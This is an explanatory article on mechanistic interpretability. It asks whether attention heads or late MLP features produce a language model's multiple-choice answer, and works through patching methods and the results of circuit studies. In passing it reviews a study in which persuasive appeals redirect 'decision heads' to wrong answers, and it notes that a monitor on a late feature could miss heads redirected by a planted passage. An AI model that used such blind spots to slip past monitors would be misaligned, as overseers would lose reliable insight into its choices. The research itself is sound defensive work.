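# Attention heads or late MLP features: explaining how a language model makes a choice

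## How attention heads and MLP layers each contribute to a model's choice

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain a set of attention heads and one multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one, and MLP layers then transform the information at each token. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to trace a model's outputs back to components like these. Some of the outputs it studies are choices, such as which answer to give to a multiple-choice question, which tool to call, or which action to take.

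Researchers explain such choices in two ways. For example, an Anthropic team asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model answered "B". According to the attention account, heads at the end of the prompt attended to option B and copied its letter to the output. According to the MLP account, a feature in a late MLP layer, something like a "say B" unit, wrote the letter.

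Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced this answer in *Circuit Tracing* and found both a direct path from the "B" in the prompt to the "B" in the output and a path through a "say B" feature. Neither path explained why the model chose 1945 over 1776. They concluded that the interesting part of the computation lay in where the heads attended, which their method left out. This is only one prompt, but the conclusion carries some weight because their tool breaks down MLP layers and reveals little about attention.

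Here, a model's choice means only which option's token gets the highest score at the last position of the prompt. "Late" has no standard definition, but the last quarter of the layers is a reasonable convention. In a 32-layer model, those are layers 25 to 32.

### The residual stream

At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream. It starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token, and every attention head and MLP layer then adds a vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and components affect one another only through what they add to it and read from it. Whatever a component adds stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it.

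Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, a study of multiple-choice answers, give the update for one layer. In slightly simpler notation it is

$$r_i^{(\ell)} = r_i^{(\ell-1)} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{(\ell,h)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

where $r_i^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ is the output of head $h$, and $m_i^{(\ell)}$ is the output of the MLP layer.

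In the standard design, a layer's heads add to the stream before its MLP layer reads it, an order the equation doesn't show. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the layer in two steps for this reason, and note that the Pythia models run the heads and MLP layer in parallel instead. The order matters a bit for the dispute. In a standard model, an MLP layer can respond to a letter that a head copied within the same layer, so "the head did it" and "the MLP did it" can be claims about two halves of one layer. In a Pythia model, the earliest MLP layer that can respond is in the next layer.

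After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. The result is one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a further step turns logits into probabilities. For a choice between two options the useful number is the logit difference, one option's logit minus the other's. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) gives the example of the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome", and recommends the measure partly because it can reveal components that push against the answer. With $u_A$ and $u_B$ as the unembedding vectors of the two letters, $T$ as the last position and $L$ as the last layer,

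$$\text{logit}(B) - \text{logit}(A) = r_T^{(L)} \cdot (u_B - u_A)$$

*For What Reason?* (2026) uses the same dot product to study a model's choice between the words "able" and "unable". Since $r_T^{(L)}$ is a sum, the logit difference is a sum too, with one term for the starting embedding and one for each head and each MLP layer. (This ignores layer normalization, a rescaling step that complicates the arithmetic.)

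Those terms alone don't settle the dispute, because they measure each component's direct effect and not its total effect, which includes what later components do with its output. Suppose a head halfway up the model contributes +0.5 towards B and a late MLP layer contributes +3. The MLP layer's direct effect is six times as large, but if it responds only because the head has delivered a "B", removing the head eliminates both contributions.

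### What a head does

An attention head performs two computations, and it helps to keep them apart. The QK circuit (for query and key) determines where the head attends. It compares the vector at the current position $i$ with the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$\alpha_{i,j} \propto \exp\left(r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j\right)$$

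The OV circuit (for output and value) determines what the head writes, given those weights:

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{i,j}\, W_{OV}\, r_j$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer. If the score is 2 for the token "B" and 0 for the token "A", and all other positions get negligible weight, the weights are about 0.88 and 0.12. The head applies $W_{OV}$ to each token's vector, then writes 0.88 times the result for "B" plus 0.12 times the result for "A". The head is copying when $W_{OV}$ turns the vector for "B" into one that raises the logit of "B".

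Attention heads seem to do a lot of copying. In a one-layer toy model without MLPs, Elhage and colleagues classed 10 of 12 heads as significantly copying, using a test on the OV matrix that they admit is imperfect. The best-known copier is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied in models of many sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that came next, and copies that token. If a story has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and the text now reads "Aunt", the head raises the score of "Sally". This takes two heads, because an earlier head must first mark each position with the token before it.

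Attention heads are much worse than MLP layers at combining information. Once the attention weights are set, a head's output depends only on the tokens it attends to. For example, Elhage and colleagues note that if a single head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

Only attention heads can carry information across positions, because an MLP layer reads the vector at one position and adds to that same vector. The text "(B) 1945" sits several tokens before the end of the prompt, so information about it can reach the last position only through a head. Any MLP account must therefore include attention when the options are in the prompt. The disagreement is over whether the heads deliver the chosen letter or information from which the MLP layers still have to make the choice.

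The attention account leaves room for MLP layers, and may need them. A head can pick out 1945 only if something has already marked it as the right answer, and MLP layers lower in the model may do this. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) returned to the World War II question with QK attributions, which split a head's attention score into contributions from pairs of features. They found that a fairly small group of heads attended to option B because "correct answer" features were active on its tokens. They could only partly trace how those features arose.

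### What an MLP layer does

An MLP layer consists of thousands of units, or neurons, each with a pattern it responds to and a vector it writes in response. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, express this as

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

where $x$ is the vector at one position, $k_i$ is the unit's "key", $v_i$ is its "value", and $f$ is a function such as ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. The better $x$ lines up with the key, the more of the value vector the unit adds.

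In the MLP account, a late unit detects a pattern in the text and promotes a token. For example, in the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined, one unit in layer 13 responded to text ending in a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". Another, in layer 15, had a value vector that favored the token "part", and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 training passages that activated the unit most, such as "owing in large part".

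The same study also gives reasons to doubt that a single unit accounts for each choice. In layers 1 to 10, the top token of a unit's value vector almost never matched the next word of the passage that activated the unit most strongly. From layer 11 the rate climbed to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority of units. A typical passage activated hundreds of units in each layer, and in at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single unit. If a late MLP layer does write the choice, many units may be writing it together.

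MLP layers can also combine information that attention heads bring to a position. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that bring "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" to one position, where an MLP layer activates a feature for the bridge itself. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a similar hypothetical circuit, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that responds to the combination raises the logit of "Prize".

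The attention head and the MLP neuron both contribute to the output "Prize". The neuron produces the word, which no head could have copied because it isn't in the prompt. Without the head, though, the neuron would have only "Peace" as input. In the A-or-B question, the letter is already in the prompt, so copying alone could explain the model's choice.

### Features, sparse autoencoders and transcoders

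Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers prefer to work with features, which are directions in a model's activations that each track one recognizable thing. Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in the small model GPT-2 that responds most to word fragments such as "owsky", "kowski" and "zyk", which suggests that it detects Polish surnames.

Researchers find most of these features with sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector from a few features out of many thousands. These features describe what the vector contains, for example "1945" and "correct answer". A transcoder learns to predict an MLP layer's output from its input, also with few features active at a time, so its features describe what the layer does. One feature might detect "correct answer is B" in the input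 and add "say B" to the output.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The "say B" feature in their trace is one of these, so it may not belong to a single MLP layer.

A transcoder is also a substitute for the MLP layer, and it may not work the way the original does. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, the top next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (To analyze a single prompt, they add correction terms that make the outputs match exactly.) *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared transcoder features with the units of the real MLP layer and found that most had no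 close counterpart there. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues suspect that the transcoder may create features that the original layer lacks, but I would be cautious about that inference.

 

The comparison treats single units as the standard, but transcoders are used because a feature may be spread over many units.

### Ablation and activation patching

A label like "say B" is a hypothesis, and researchers test it by intervening on the model. One intervention, ablation, removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or to its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside the model. If zeroing one head shrinks the logit difference between B and A, the head was contributing to the choice, directly or through later components.

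Activation patching replaces a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one MLP layer's output with the saved version, and measures how far the scores move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, the swap isolates the parts of the model that handle the landmark. Ablation is less specific because it also destroys whatever else the component was doing, such as keeping the output in English.

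An edit or monitor on the wrong component can miss the computation that determines the model's choice. Sun and colleagues trace the wrong answers a model gives after being persuaded to a few mid-layer heads. They propose fixing this by changing those heads' key weights, which help determine where the heads attend. A monitor on a late "say B" feature might detect that the model is about to answer B but miss that a planted passage had redirected the heads, though this is an inference rather than an experimental result.

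*Weight Patching* (2026) points out that a component can matter under activation patching without holding the relevant capability in its own weights. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) identified the most important heads and MLP layers for each of six tasks in five models, then ablated them. Ablating a task's own components lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's components under one selection method, and by 5.4 points more under the other. The sets overlapped heavily, mostly in MLP layers, so editing a whole MLP layer to fix one kind of choice may well disturb others.

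## What the two explanations predict when parts of the model are swapped

The attention account and the MLP account usually predict the same answer to a given prompt, so researchers have to change something inside the model to tell them apart. If an attention head copies the chosen label to the output, replacing the head's output with its output from a prompt that has a different answer should change the choice, even if the outputs of all later MLP layers stay fixed. If a late MLP layer writes the choice, replacing the head's output should not change the choice as long as the MLP layer's output stays fixed, but replacing the MLP layer's output alone should.

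The MLP account doesn't specify where the MLP layer gets its information. The layer might use something that an earlier head brought to the last position, in which case the head under study is irrelevant. Or it might use the output of the head under study, in which case that head is essential but doesn't write the answer. The head could also write part of the answer, with the MLP layer adding to it.

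### Direct effect and total effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, define a component's total effect as the change in the output when a researcher alters the component and lets everything after it respond. The direct effect is the change when everything else keeps the value it had on the original prompt. Write $d$ for the logit difference, $h$ for a head's output on the original prompt, $h'$ for its replacement, and $M$ for all the other components. Then

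$$\text{total effect} = d(h \to h') - d_{\text{clean}}$$

$$\text{direct effect} = d(h \to h',\ M = M_{\text{clean}}) - d_{\text{clean}}$$

Ordinary activation patching and ablation both measure total effects. The direct effect is easier to compute, because it is the dot product of $h' - h$ with the difference between the two options' unembedding vectors if the researcher holds the scale of the final normalization step fixed. The rest of the head's influence passes through later components and is its indirect effect.

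Some papers use "direct effect" and "indirect effect" differently. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) treats a change to the prompt as the cause and defines its "direct effect" as the part that does not pass through the component under study. A head that matters a lot therefore has a large indirect effect in that paper, even if it writes straight to the output.

### Four mechanisms that give the same answer

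A toy example shows what these measurements can distinguish. Suppose we give a model a question with two options, (X) 1776 and (Y) 1945. The clean prompt asks when World War II ended, and the counterfactual prompt asks when the United States declared independence. Let $d$ be the logit of "Y" minus the logit of "X".

One head writes a signal $s$, which is 1 when it favors Y and -1 when it favors X. Two late MLP features, one promoting Y and the other promoting X, write a similar signal $f$, which is the Y feature's activation minus the X feature's. Two features are needed because a feature's activation usually can't go below zero. On the clean prompt, $s$ and $f$ are both 1 and $d$ is 4. On the counterfactual prompt, both are -1 and $d$ is -4.

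At least four mechanisms fit these numbers. In Model A, the head copies the label and the features have no effect on the answer. In Model B, the features use information already at the last position, and the head has no effect. In Model C, the features read the head's signal and write the whole answer. In Model D, the head writes part of the answer and the features amplify it. The table gives $d$ after three patches, each of which puts counterfactual values into a run on the clean prompt.

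| Model | Formula | Patch the head | Patch the head, hold the MLP at its clean value | Patch the MLP, leave the head clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: head copies | $d = 4s$ | -4 | -4 | 4 |
| B: MLP uses other information | $d = 4f$ | 4 | 4 | -4 |
| C: MLP reads the head | $d = 4f$, $f = s$ | -4 | 4 | -4 |
| D: MLP amplifies the head | $d = s + 3f$, $f = s$ | -4 | 2 | -2 |

Patching the head and letting the MLP change in response gives -4 for every model except B, so it identifies only B. Patching the head while holding the MLP at its clean value separates A, C and D, but B and C both stay at 4. Patching the MLP doesn't separate B from C either. No single patch identifies all four models, but the results of the two head patches together do.

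Model D also shows how to divide the head's effect between its direct path and the path through the MLP. Patching the head takes $d$ from 4 to -4, a total effect of -8. With the MLP held fixed, patching the head lowers $d$ only to 2, so the direct effect is -2. The remaining -6, or 75% of the total, passes through the MLP.

The last two columns sum to zero in every row. This must happen whenever the two contributions simply add, because the two results then sum to the clean score plus the counterfactual score, which is 4 - 4. If the sum were far from zero in a real model, the head and the MLP layer would be interacting. For example, the MLP layer might promote Y only when the head does. A figure like 75% would then depend on which component the researcher patched first.

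To hold the MLP layers fixed in a real model, a researcher saves their outputs on the clean prompt, then reruns the prompt, patching in the head's replacement output and restoring each later MLP output to its saved value. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* to study refusals of harmful requests. They found that restoring later MLP outputs undid much more of an attention patch's effect than restoring later attention outputs did.

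### Path patching

Path patching replaces a component's output along some routes through the model and leaves it unchanged along others. Wang, Variengien and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to study how the small model GPT-2 picks the name that finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They replaced one head's output, froze every other head at its original output, and let the MLP layers recompute. This removes the influence the replaced head has through other heads but keeps its influence through the MLP layers.

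Wang and colleagues call the result the head's direct effect on the logits, but it isn't direct in McGrath and colleagues' sense. In the toy example, it would be -4 for Models A, C and D. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) uses the same setup on a larger GPT-2. In either study, a large "direct effect" shows that the head's effect reached the output without passing through another head, but not how much the MLP layers contributed. Wang and colleagues have separate evidence, from the heads' OV circuits, that the heads copy.

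Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, used the stricter definition of a direct effect, which excludes routes through MLP layers as well as through heads. They studied how Pythia-2.8b answers questions about a short story when the answer is a word in the story. Although this looks like a copying task, the main direct effects came from late MLP layers. This result counts against Model A as the whole explanation, but Models B, C and D could all produce it.

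Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalized the method to any set of routes. Their worked example is a two-layer network, and its layers can stand for a head $h$ followed by an MLP layer $m$. They give each route from input to output its own copy of the prompt:

$$\text{output} = m\big(h(x_3) + x_2\big) + h(x_1) + x_0$$

In a normal run, all four copies are identical. Replacing only $x_1$ changes what the head writes directly to the output. Replacing only $x_3$ changes what the MLP layer reads from the head, and replacing only $x_2$ changes what the MLP layer reads from the rest of the residual stream. Model A responds only to $x_1$, Model B only to $x_2$ and Model C only to $x_3$, while Model D responds to both $x_1$ and $x_3$. Patching the whole MLP layer replaces $x_2$ and $x_3$ together, so it can't distinguish Model B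 from Model C.

A researcher can also test a complete explanation this way, by replacing the input to every route the explanation treats as irrelevant and checking that the output stays the same. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did this for induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. The simple two-head explanation accounted for only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's prediction error. Adding more routes raised this to 73.5%. Part of the gap came from a head that also copied earlier words likely to recur, whether or not they fitted the induction pattern. So even when a head does copy, what it copies may depend on more than one rule.

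### Patching only where a head attends

A head's output depends both on where it attends and on what it reads there, and patching the whole output changes both. Let $\alpha_j$ be the head's attention weight on token $j$ and $v_j$ the vector that its OV circuit would write for that token, with primes for the counterfactual prompt. Then there are three possible patches:

$$\text{whole output: } \sum_j \alpha'_j v'_j \qquad \text{pattern only: } \sum_j \alpha'_j v_j \qquad \text{values only: } \sum_j \alpha_j v'_j$$

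*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, separately patches a head's attention scores, the values it reads, and its whole output.

For example, suppose a head gives weight 0.88 to the token "Y" and 0.12 to "X" on the clean prompt, and the reverse on the counterfactual prompt. On both prompts, "Y" contributes 1 to the head's signal per unit of weight, and "X" contributes -1. The clean signal is 0.88 - 0.12 = 0.76. Patching only the pattern changes the signal to -0.76, as does patching the whole output, while patching only the values leaves it at 0.76.

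The result would be different for a head that always attends to the end of the question, where earlier layers have already stored the answer. Because this head only passes along the stored answer, patching its attention pattern would do nothing, but patching its values would flip the signal.

In the attention account, the QK circuit selects an option and the OV circuit copies it, so patching the pattern should do nearly as much as patching the whole output. Sun and colleagues found roughly this for the wrong answers that persuasion produces. But this result doesn't rule out the MLP account. In Models C and D, changing the pattern flips $s$, the features change with it, and $d$ falls to -4, just as it does in Model A. To distinguish the two accounts, the researcher still has to hold the MLP layers fixed while patching the pattern.

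In one of Variengien and Winsor's experiments, redirecting the heads wasn't enough. They gave Pythia-2.8b a story and asked which season it took place in, but forced every head's attention over the story to match a run that asked for the main character's name. The model gave the name an average probability of only 0.14, against 0.06 for the season. The name's probability reached 0.69 when they instead replaced the residual stream at the last position, partway through the model, with the one from a prompt that asked for a name.

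With the attention forced, the heads' direct effects were about as large as when the model was actually answering a question about the name. The MLP layers' direct effects were 26% lower on the paper's measure. Variengien and Winsor suspect that the late MLP layers could still read the original question and suppressed an answer that didn't fit it, though they didn't test this. Replacing the residual stream also changed what the MLP layers read, so this isn't a clean comparison between a head's pattern and its whole output. Still, it suggests that the right attention pattern can be far from enough to produce the answer.

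### Giving the options new labels

Another test changes the prompt by replacing the option labels (X) and (Y) with arbitrary tokens, such as (plum) and (fork). A head that copies whatever label it attends to should output the new label through the same OV circuit. A feature that specifically promotes "Y" should stay inactive. If the choice depended on that feature, either other features must take over or the model should do worse.

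Correct answers after relabeling are only weak evidence for copying. The model may also have a "say fork" feature, or its MLP layers may amplify any label that an attention head copies. Wrong answers are ambiguous too, because odd labels could disrupt the model in other ways.

A stronger version patches between prompts with different labels. Suppose the correct answer is the second option, labeled (fork), and the researcher patches the head's output into a prompt whose options are labeled (X) and (Y). The score of "fork" should rise if the head carries the label itself, while the score of "Y" should rise if it carries something like "the second option". *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses the same logic in a control that patches heads from a prompt with the same rule but different random tokens. Any benefit that remains must come from information that doesn't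 depend on the particular tokens.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with names. In the sentence about Mary and John, a group of heads steers later heads away from John, the name that appears twice. Patching in the group's output from a sentence with random names in the same positions reduced the logit difference between the two names from 3.55 to 2.45. Patching from a sentence with the same names, but with the first mentions of Mary and John swapped, reduced the difference to -0.99, so the model favored the wrong name. These heads mostly carry information about where a name is and, to a lesser extent, which name it is.

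### Where the tests run out

Some mechanisms are indistinguishable on natural prompts. If an MLP feature pair reads only one head and responds to it linearly, as in Models C and D, then $f$ equals $s$ on every prompt, so $4s$, $4f$ and $s + 3f$ always give the same number. More generally, if $d = ps + qf$ and $f = ks$, we can measure only the combined strength $p + qk$ from natural prompts, not how much of it comes from the head and how much from the features.

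We can separate the two parts only by artificially holding a value fixed, which creates a state that no prompt produces, such as $s = -1$ and $f = 1$. In a real model, later layers may respond to that state in ways they never would otherwise. If Variengien and Winsor are right in what they suspect about the late MLP layers, the attention patterns they forced caused such a response.

The distinction matters for editing the model, because setting $f$ to zero on the clean prompt leaves $d$ at 4 in Model A but reduces it to 1 in Model D and to 0 in Model C. It doesn't matter for predicting the model's answers, since a monitor on the head would work as well as one on the features.

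Natural prompts would again help distinguish the models if the relationship between $f$ and $s$ were less regular. Suppose the features respond to the head only when $s$ is larger than 0.5. A prompt with $s = 0.4$ would then give $d = 1.6$ in Model A, 0.4 in Model D and 0 in Model C. A second source of information for the features would also help, because $f$ would not always rise and fall with $s$.

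Averages can also hide the mechanism. If a model works like Model A on half of its prompts and like Model C on the other half, patching the head with the MLP held gives an average $d$ of 0. A single mixed mechanism, $d = 2s + 2f$, gives the same average, with $d = 0$ on every prompt. This is a realistic concern because Variengien and Winsor found that the components with the largest direct effects overlapped by only 18% on average from one prompt to another, compared with 83% when they remeasured the same prompts. One head contributed strongly to answers about the story's city only when the city was Cusco. Researchers should therefore look at results for individual prompts as well as the mean.

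Redundancy can make an important head look irrelevant. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of several identical components that determine an output by majority vote. Patching one changes nothing, which looks like Model B, so the researcher has to patch the group. Similarly, when a researcher ablates a component, later layers can partly compensate for the loss.

Even a clear result shows only which component wrote the answer last, and a different component may have determined it. For example, the head might attend to Y only because a lower MLP layer has marked 1945 as correct. In that case, patching the head, holding the late MLP layers fixed and patching the attention pattern would all favor Model A, even though an MLP layer determined the choice. The "correct answer" features that Kamath and colleagues found might work this way.

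Other heads can also determine what a copying head selects. Merullo and colleagues gave their GPT-2 model a list of three colored objects and asked for the color of one. Some heads gathered information about which object the question named, and later heads copied a color. Blocking the gathering heads from attending to the question cut accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about what random guessing would give. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads left it at 49.9%. The copying heads were still intact but no longer received the information about which color to copy.

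To check whether an earlier component works by redirecting a head's attention, a researcher can patch the component while holding the attention pattern at its clean value, as Sun and colleagues did. If redirection is the whole mechanism, the patch should no longer change the answer. If the answer still changes, the component must also affect it some other way, perhaps by changing the values the head reads or by acting through a late MLP layer.

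## The case that attention heads copy the choice from the context

The best evidence for the attention account comes from multiple-choice questions. The prompt already contains the letter the model must output, and researchers can move the correct answer to another letter while changing almost nothing else.

### Early work on multiple-choice questions

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the components that produce the correct letter for multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They focused on how the model matches an answer it knows to its letter, for example by working out that 1945, the year World War II ended, is option B. Smaller models can know the answer without being able to do this. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla got 32% of questions right when the researchers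 compared the probabilities of the answers' text, but only 26%, about chance, when they compared the letters. The large model got 65% with the text and 68% with the letters.

The researchers ranked every head and MLP layer by its direct effect on the correct letter. They found that 45 components, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. When they patched in all 45 from a question with a different answer, the model mostly switched to that answer's letter. Some of these heads, which they call correct letter heads, attend from the last position to the letter of the correct option and raise its logit.

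The correct letter heads rely on information from earlier heads to find the right letter. In the prompt, "B" comes before "1945", and information in a transformer flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the "B" token can't encode whether the text after it is correct. Lieberum and colleagues found that a group of earlier heads, the content gatherers, attend to the text of the correct option and move information about it to the last position, where the correct letter heads use it to find the matching letter. The main content gatherer, a head in layer 24, had a much larger total effect than direct effect, as we'd expect if it works through later heads.

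The 13 MLP layers fit the attention account less well. Most of them contributed strongly to one or two letters when those letters were correct, and little to the others, much as a "say B" feature would. The study treated each MLP layer as a single unit, so it can't show whether the layers contain such features.

Later work on smaller models found a smaller role for the MLP layers. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) measured how much each part of Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer open model, directly raises the score of each answer letter. The MLP layers raised all four letters' scores by about the same amount, so they helped the model answer with a letter but didn't help it pick one. The gap between the correct letter and the rest came from attention, mainly in layers 26, 27 and 29. In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads had a noticeable effect on any letter.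 Activation patching pointed to a single head in an earlier layer, layer 24, that carried most of the information about which option the model would pick.

A test with unusual labels shows that this head doesn't simply copy a letter. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labeled the options Q, Z, R and X, Olmo's middle layers first raised the scores of A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. The model switched to the right labels only at layer 29. The researchers suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the chosen option, such as "second", and that layer 29 supplies the label at that position. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) also divides multiple-choice answering into two stages, in which the model selects an option and then binds it to a symbol.

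### How persuasion changes an answer

The most detailed case for the attention account is a study of persuasion by Sun and colleagues. They tested four open models (Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen-3 4B) on 489 factual questions with four options each. Their prompts placed a short appeal for one wrong option before the choices. Each question had nine such appeals, some logical, some emotional and some based on credibility. On questions a model had answered correctly, the appeals produced a wrong answer in 34% of cases for Gemma and up to 63% for OLMo.

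This is a good setting for activation patching, because the persuasive prompt and the clean prompt have the same question and the same options in the same order. For each component $c$, the researchers patched its output from the clean prompt into the persuasive run and measured how much of the model's confidence in the correct option came back:

$$R(c) = \text{mean}\left[\,p_{\text{correct}}(\text{persuasive run with } c \text{ patched}) - p_{\text{correct}}(\text{persuasive run})\,\right]$$

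Sun and colleagues computed this restoration score for every head and every MLP layer, and most scores were near zero. In Llama-3, a single head, number 24 in layer 17 (L17H24, counting from zero), raised the correct option's probability by 47.28 percentage points. The next best head raised it by 12.00, and the MLP layers had far smaller effects than L17H24. The other models had one or two dominant heads each, which they call decision heads.

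They then patched only each head's attention pattern. The table gives the average rise in the correct option's probability, in percentage points.

| Model | Decision head | Whole output patched | Attention pattern patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | L17H24 | 47.3 | 42.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | L29H11 | 65.7 | 56.9 |
| OLMo-2 7B | L18H19 | 36.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen-3 4B | L24H29 | 28.4 | 19.9 |
| Qwen-3 4B | L24H31 | 36.1 | 28.2 |

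Persuasion affects these heads mostly by changing where they attend. In Llama-3, the attention pattern alone had 89% of the effect of the whole output. The share was lower in the other models, down to 70% for one of the Qwen heads, so what the heads read probably changes somewhat too.

These averages cover only questions that all four models answered correctly without an appeal, and only appeals that moved the model to the intended wrong option by a clear margin. That left between 40 and 77 questions per model. The scores therefore describe how persuasion works when it clearly succeeds, and they may not hold for closer cases.

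### What a decision head writes

If a head only copies, its output should depend almost entirely on which option it attends to. Sun and colleagues checked this by examining the vectors that L17H24 writes across many prompts. Three dimensions captured 84.5% of the variation, and a fourth added only 1.9%. In those three dimensions, the vectors formed four clusters, one for each option, at the corners of a tetrahedron. The head's output jumped from the correct option's corner to the corner of the option an appeal favored when the appeal succeeded, and stayed at the correct option's corner when it failed.

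In a patching test, restoring only the tetrahedron's three dimensions of the head's output raised the correct option's probability by 50.4 points, while restoring everything else in the output lowered it by 0.4 points. So the part of the output that affects the answer is little more than a code for one of four options. This test is more informative than the tetrahedron itself, which isn't very surprising because any four points fit in three dimensions.

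The tokens of each option already carried a distinct code before the head read them. The researchers also applied the head's OV circuit to the average code for each option and compared the result with the head's output for that option. The cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The similarities between different options were much lower. In the other models, the matching option also always had the highest similarity, though the match wasn't always as close.

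The head copies the identity of an option, though, rather than a letter. The decision heads attend mostly to the line break at the end of each option, where earlier layers have stored information about the whole option. Sun and colleagues therefore compare them more to Chinchilla's content gatherers than to its correct letter heads. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) uses a similar signal, reading a model's answer from how strongly a chosen head's query at the last token matches the key at the end of each option. It also reports that models handle these questions better in their middle layers and often change to a worse answer in later layers.

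### What directs the attention

The next step was to find out why the heads attend to one option over another. Sun and colleagues approximated the QK circuit with one direction for the vector at the last position, $r_T$, and another for the vector at each earlier token, $r_j$:

$$\text{score}_j \approx (u_q \cdot r_T)\; c\; (u_k \cdot r_j)$$

Here $c$ is a fixed number. The first two factors are the same for every option, so they affect how sharply the head focuses but not which option ranks first. The ranking depends only on $u_k \cdot r_j$, which measures how much of one feature each option's tokens contain. The researchers call this feature the option-routing feature.

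To test it, they removed the feature from the keys that a decision head reads, then added it back to the last token of one option. They did this for each of the four options in turn, so an intervention with no effect would hit its target 25% of the time. At a strength of eight standard deviations, Llama-3 chose the target 56% of the time, Gemma-3 76%, OLMo-2 88% and Qwen-3 90% (with both heads steered together). Adding a random direction left the rate at 25%, as did steering the values instead of the keys.

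The intervention directly changed only the attention of one or two heads, so the result is strong evidence that their attention can determine the answer. It is weaker evidence of how much the feature matters on ordinary prompts, because eight standard deviations is a very large change. Even then, Llama-3 chose another option almost half the time.

Part of the feature comes from earlier heads that attend to the appeal. The researchers took cases where replacing the name of the favored option with a generic phrase, such as "a person" for "Christopher Columbus", restored the right answer. They then swapped the outputs of eight earlier heads between the two versions of the prompt. This closed 12% to 72% of the gap in the correct option's probability, depending on the model and the direction of the swap. The explanation of where the feature comes from is therefore less complete than the explanation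 of the decision heads.

The decision heads aren't specific to persuasion. In another test, the models read a passage that didn't contain the answer and correctly chose "cannot be determined". They also read a longer version that supplied the answer. Sun and colleagues patched heads one at a time from the longer version into the shorter one. In Llama-3, L17H24 had the largest effect of all 1,024 heads, and patching it produced the supported answer in 44.6% of 500 pairs. The top head in Gemma-3 was again L29H11, at 47.4%. The Qwen heads also ranked near the top, but patching them changed the answer in only 6.0% and 1.4% of pairs because the model strongly preferred "cannot be determined".

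The researchers also trained a small correction to the decision heads' keys, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Accuracy on persuasive prompts rose by 12 to 41 points, and the models kept more than 95% of their original correct answers on clean prompts. The same kind of correction had almost no effect when applied to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

But none of these tests held the later MLP layers fixed, so they rule out Model B but not Models C and D, in which late MLP features use the head's signal. The decision heads all sit before the last quarter of the layers, so many MLP layers come after them and could use their signal. The MLP layers' low restoration scores are evidence against a single late MLP layer writing the whole choice, but each layer would also score low if several layers each wrote part of it. Late heads also seem to play some role, since the second and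 third highest scores in Llama-3 belonged to heads in its last two layers.

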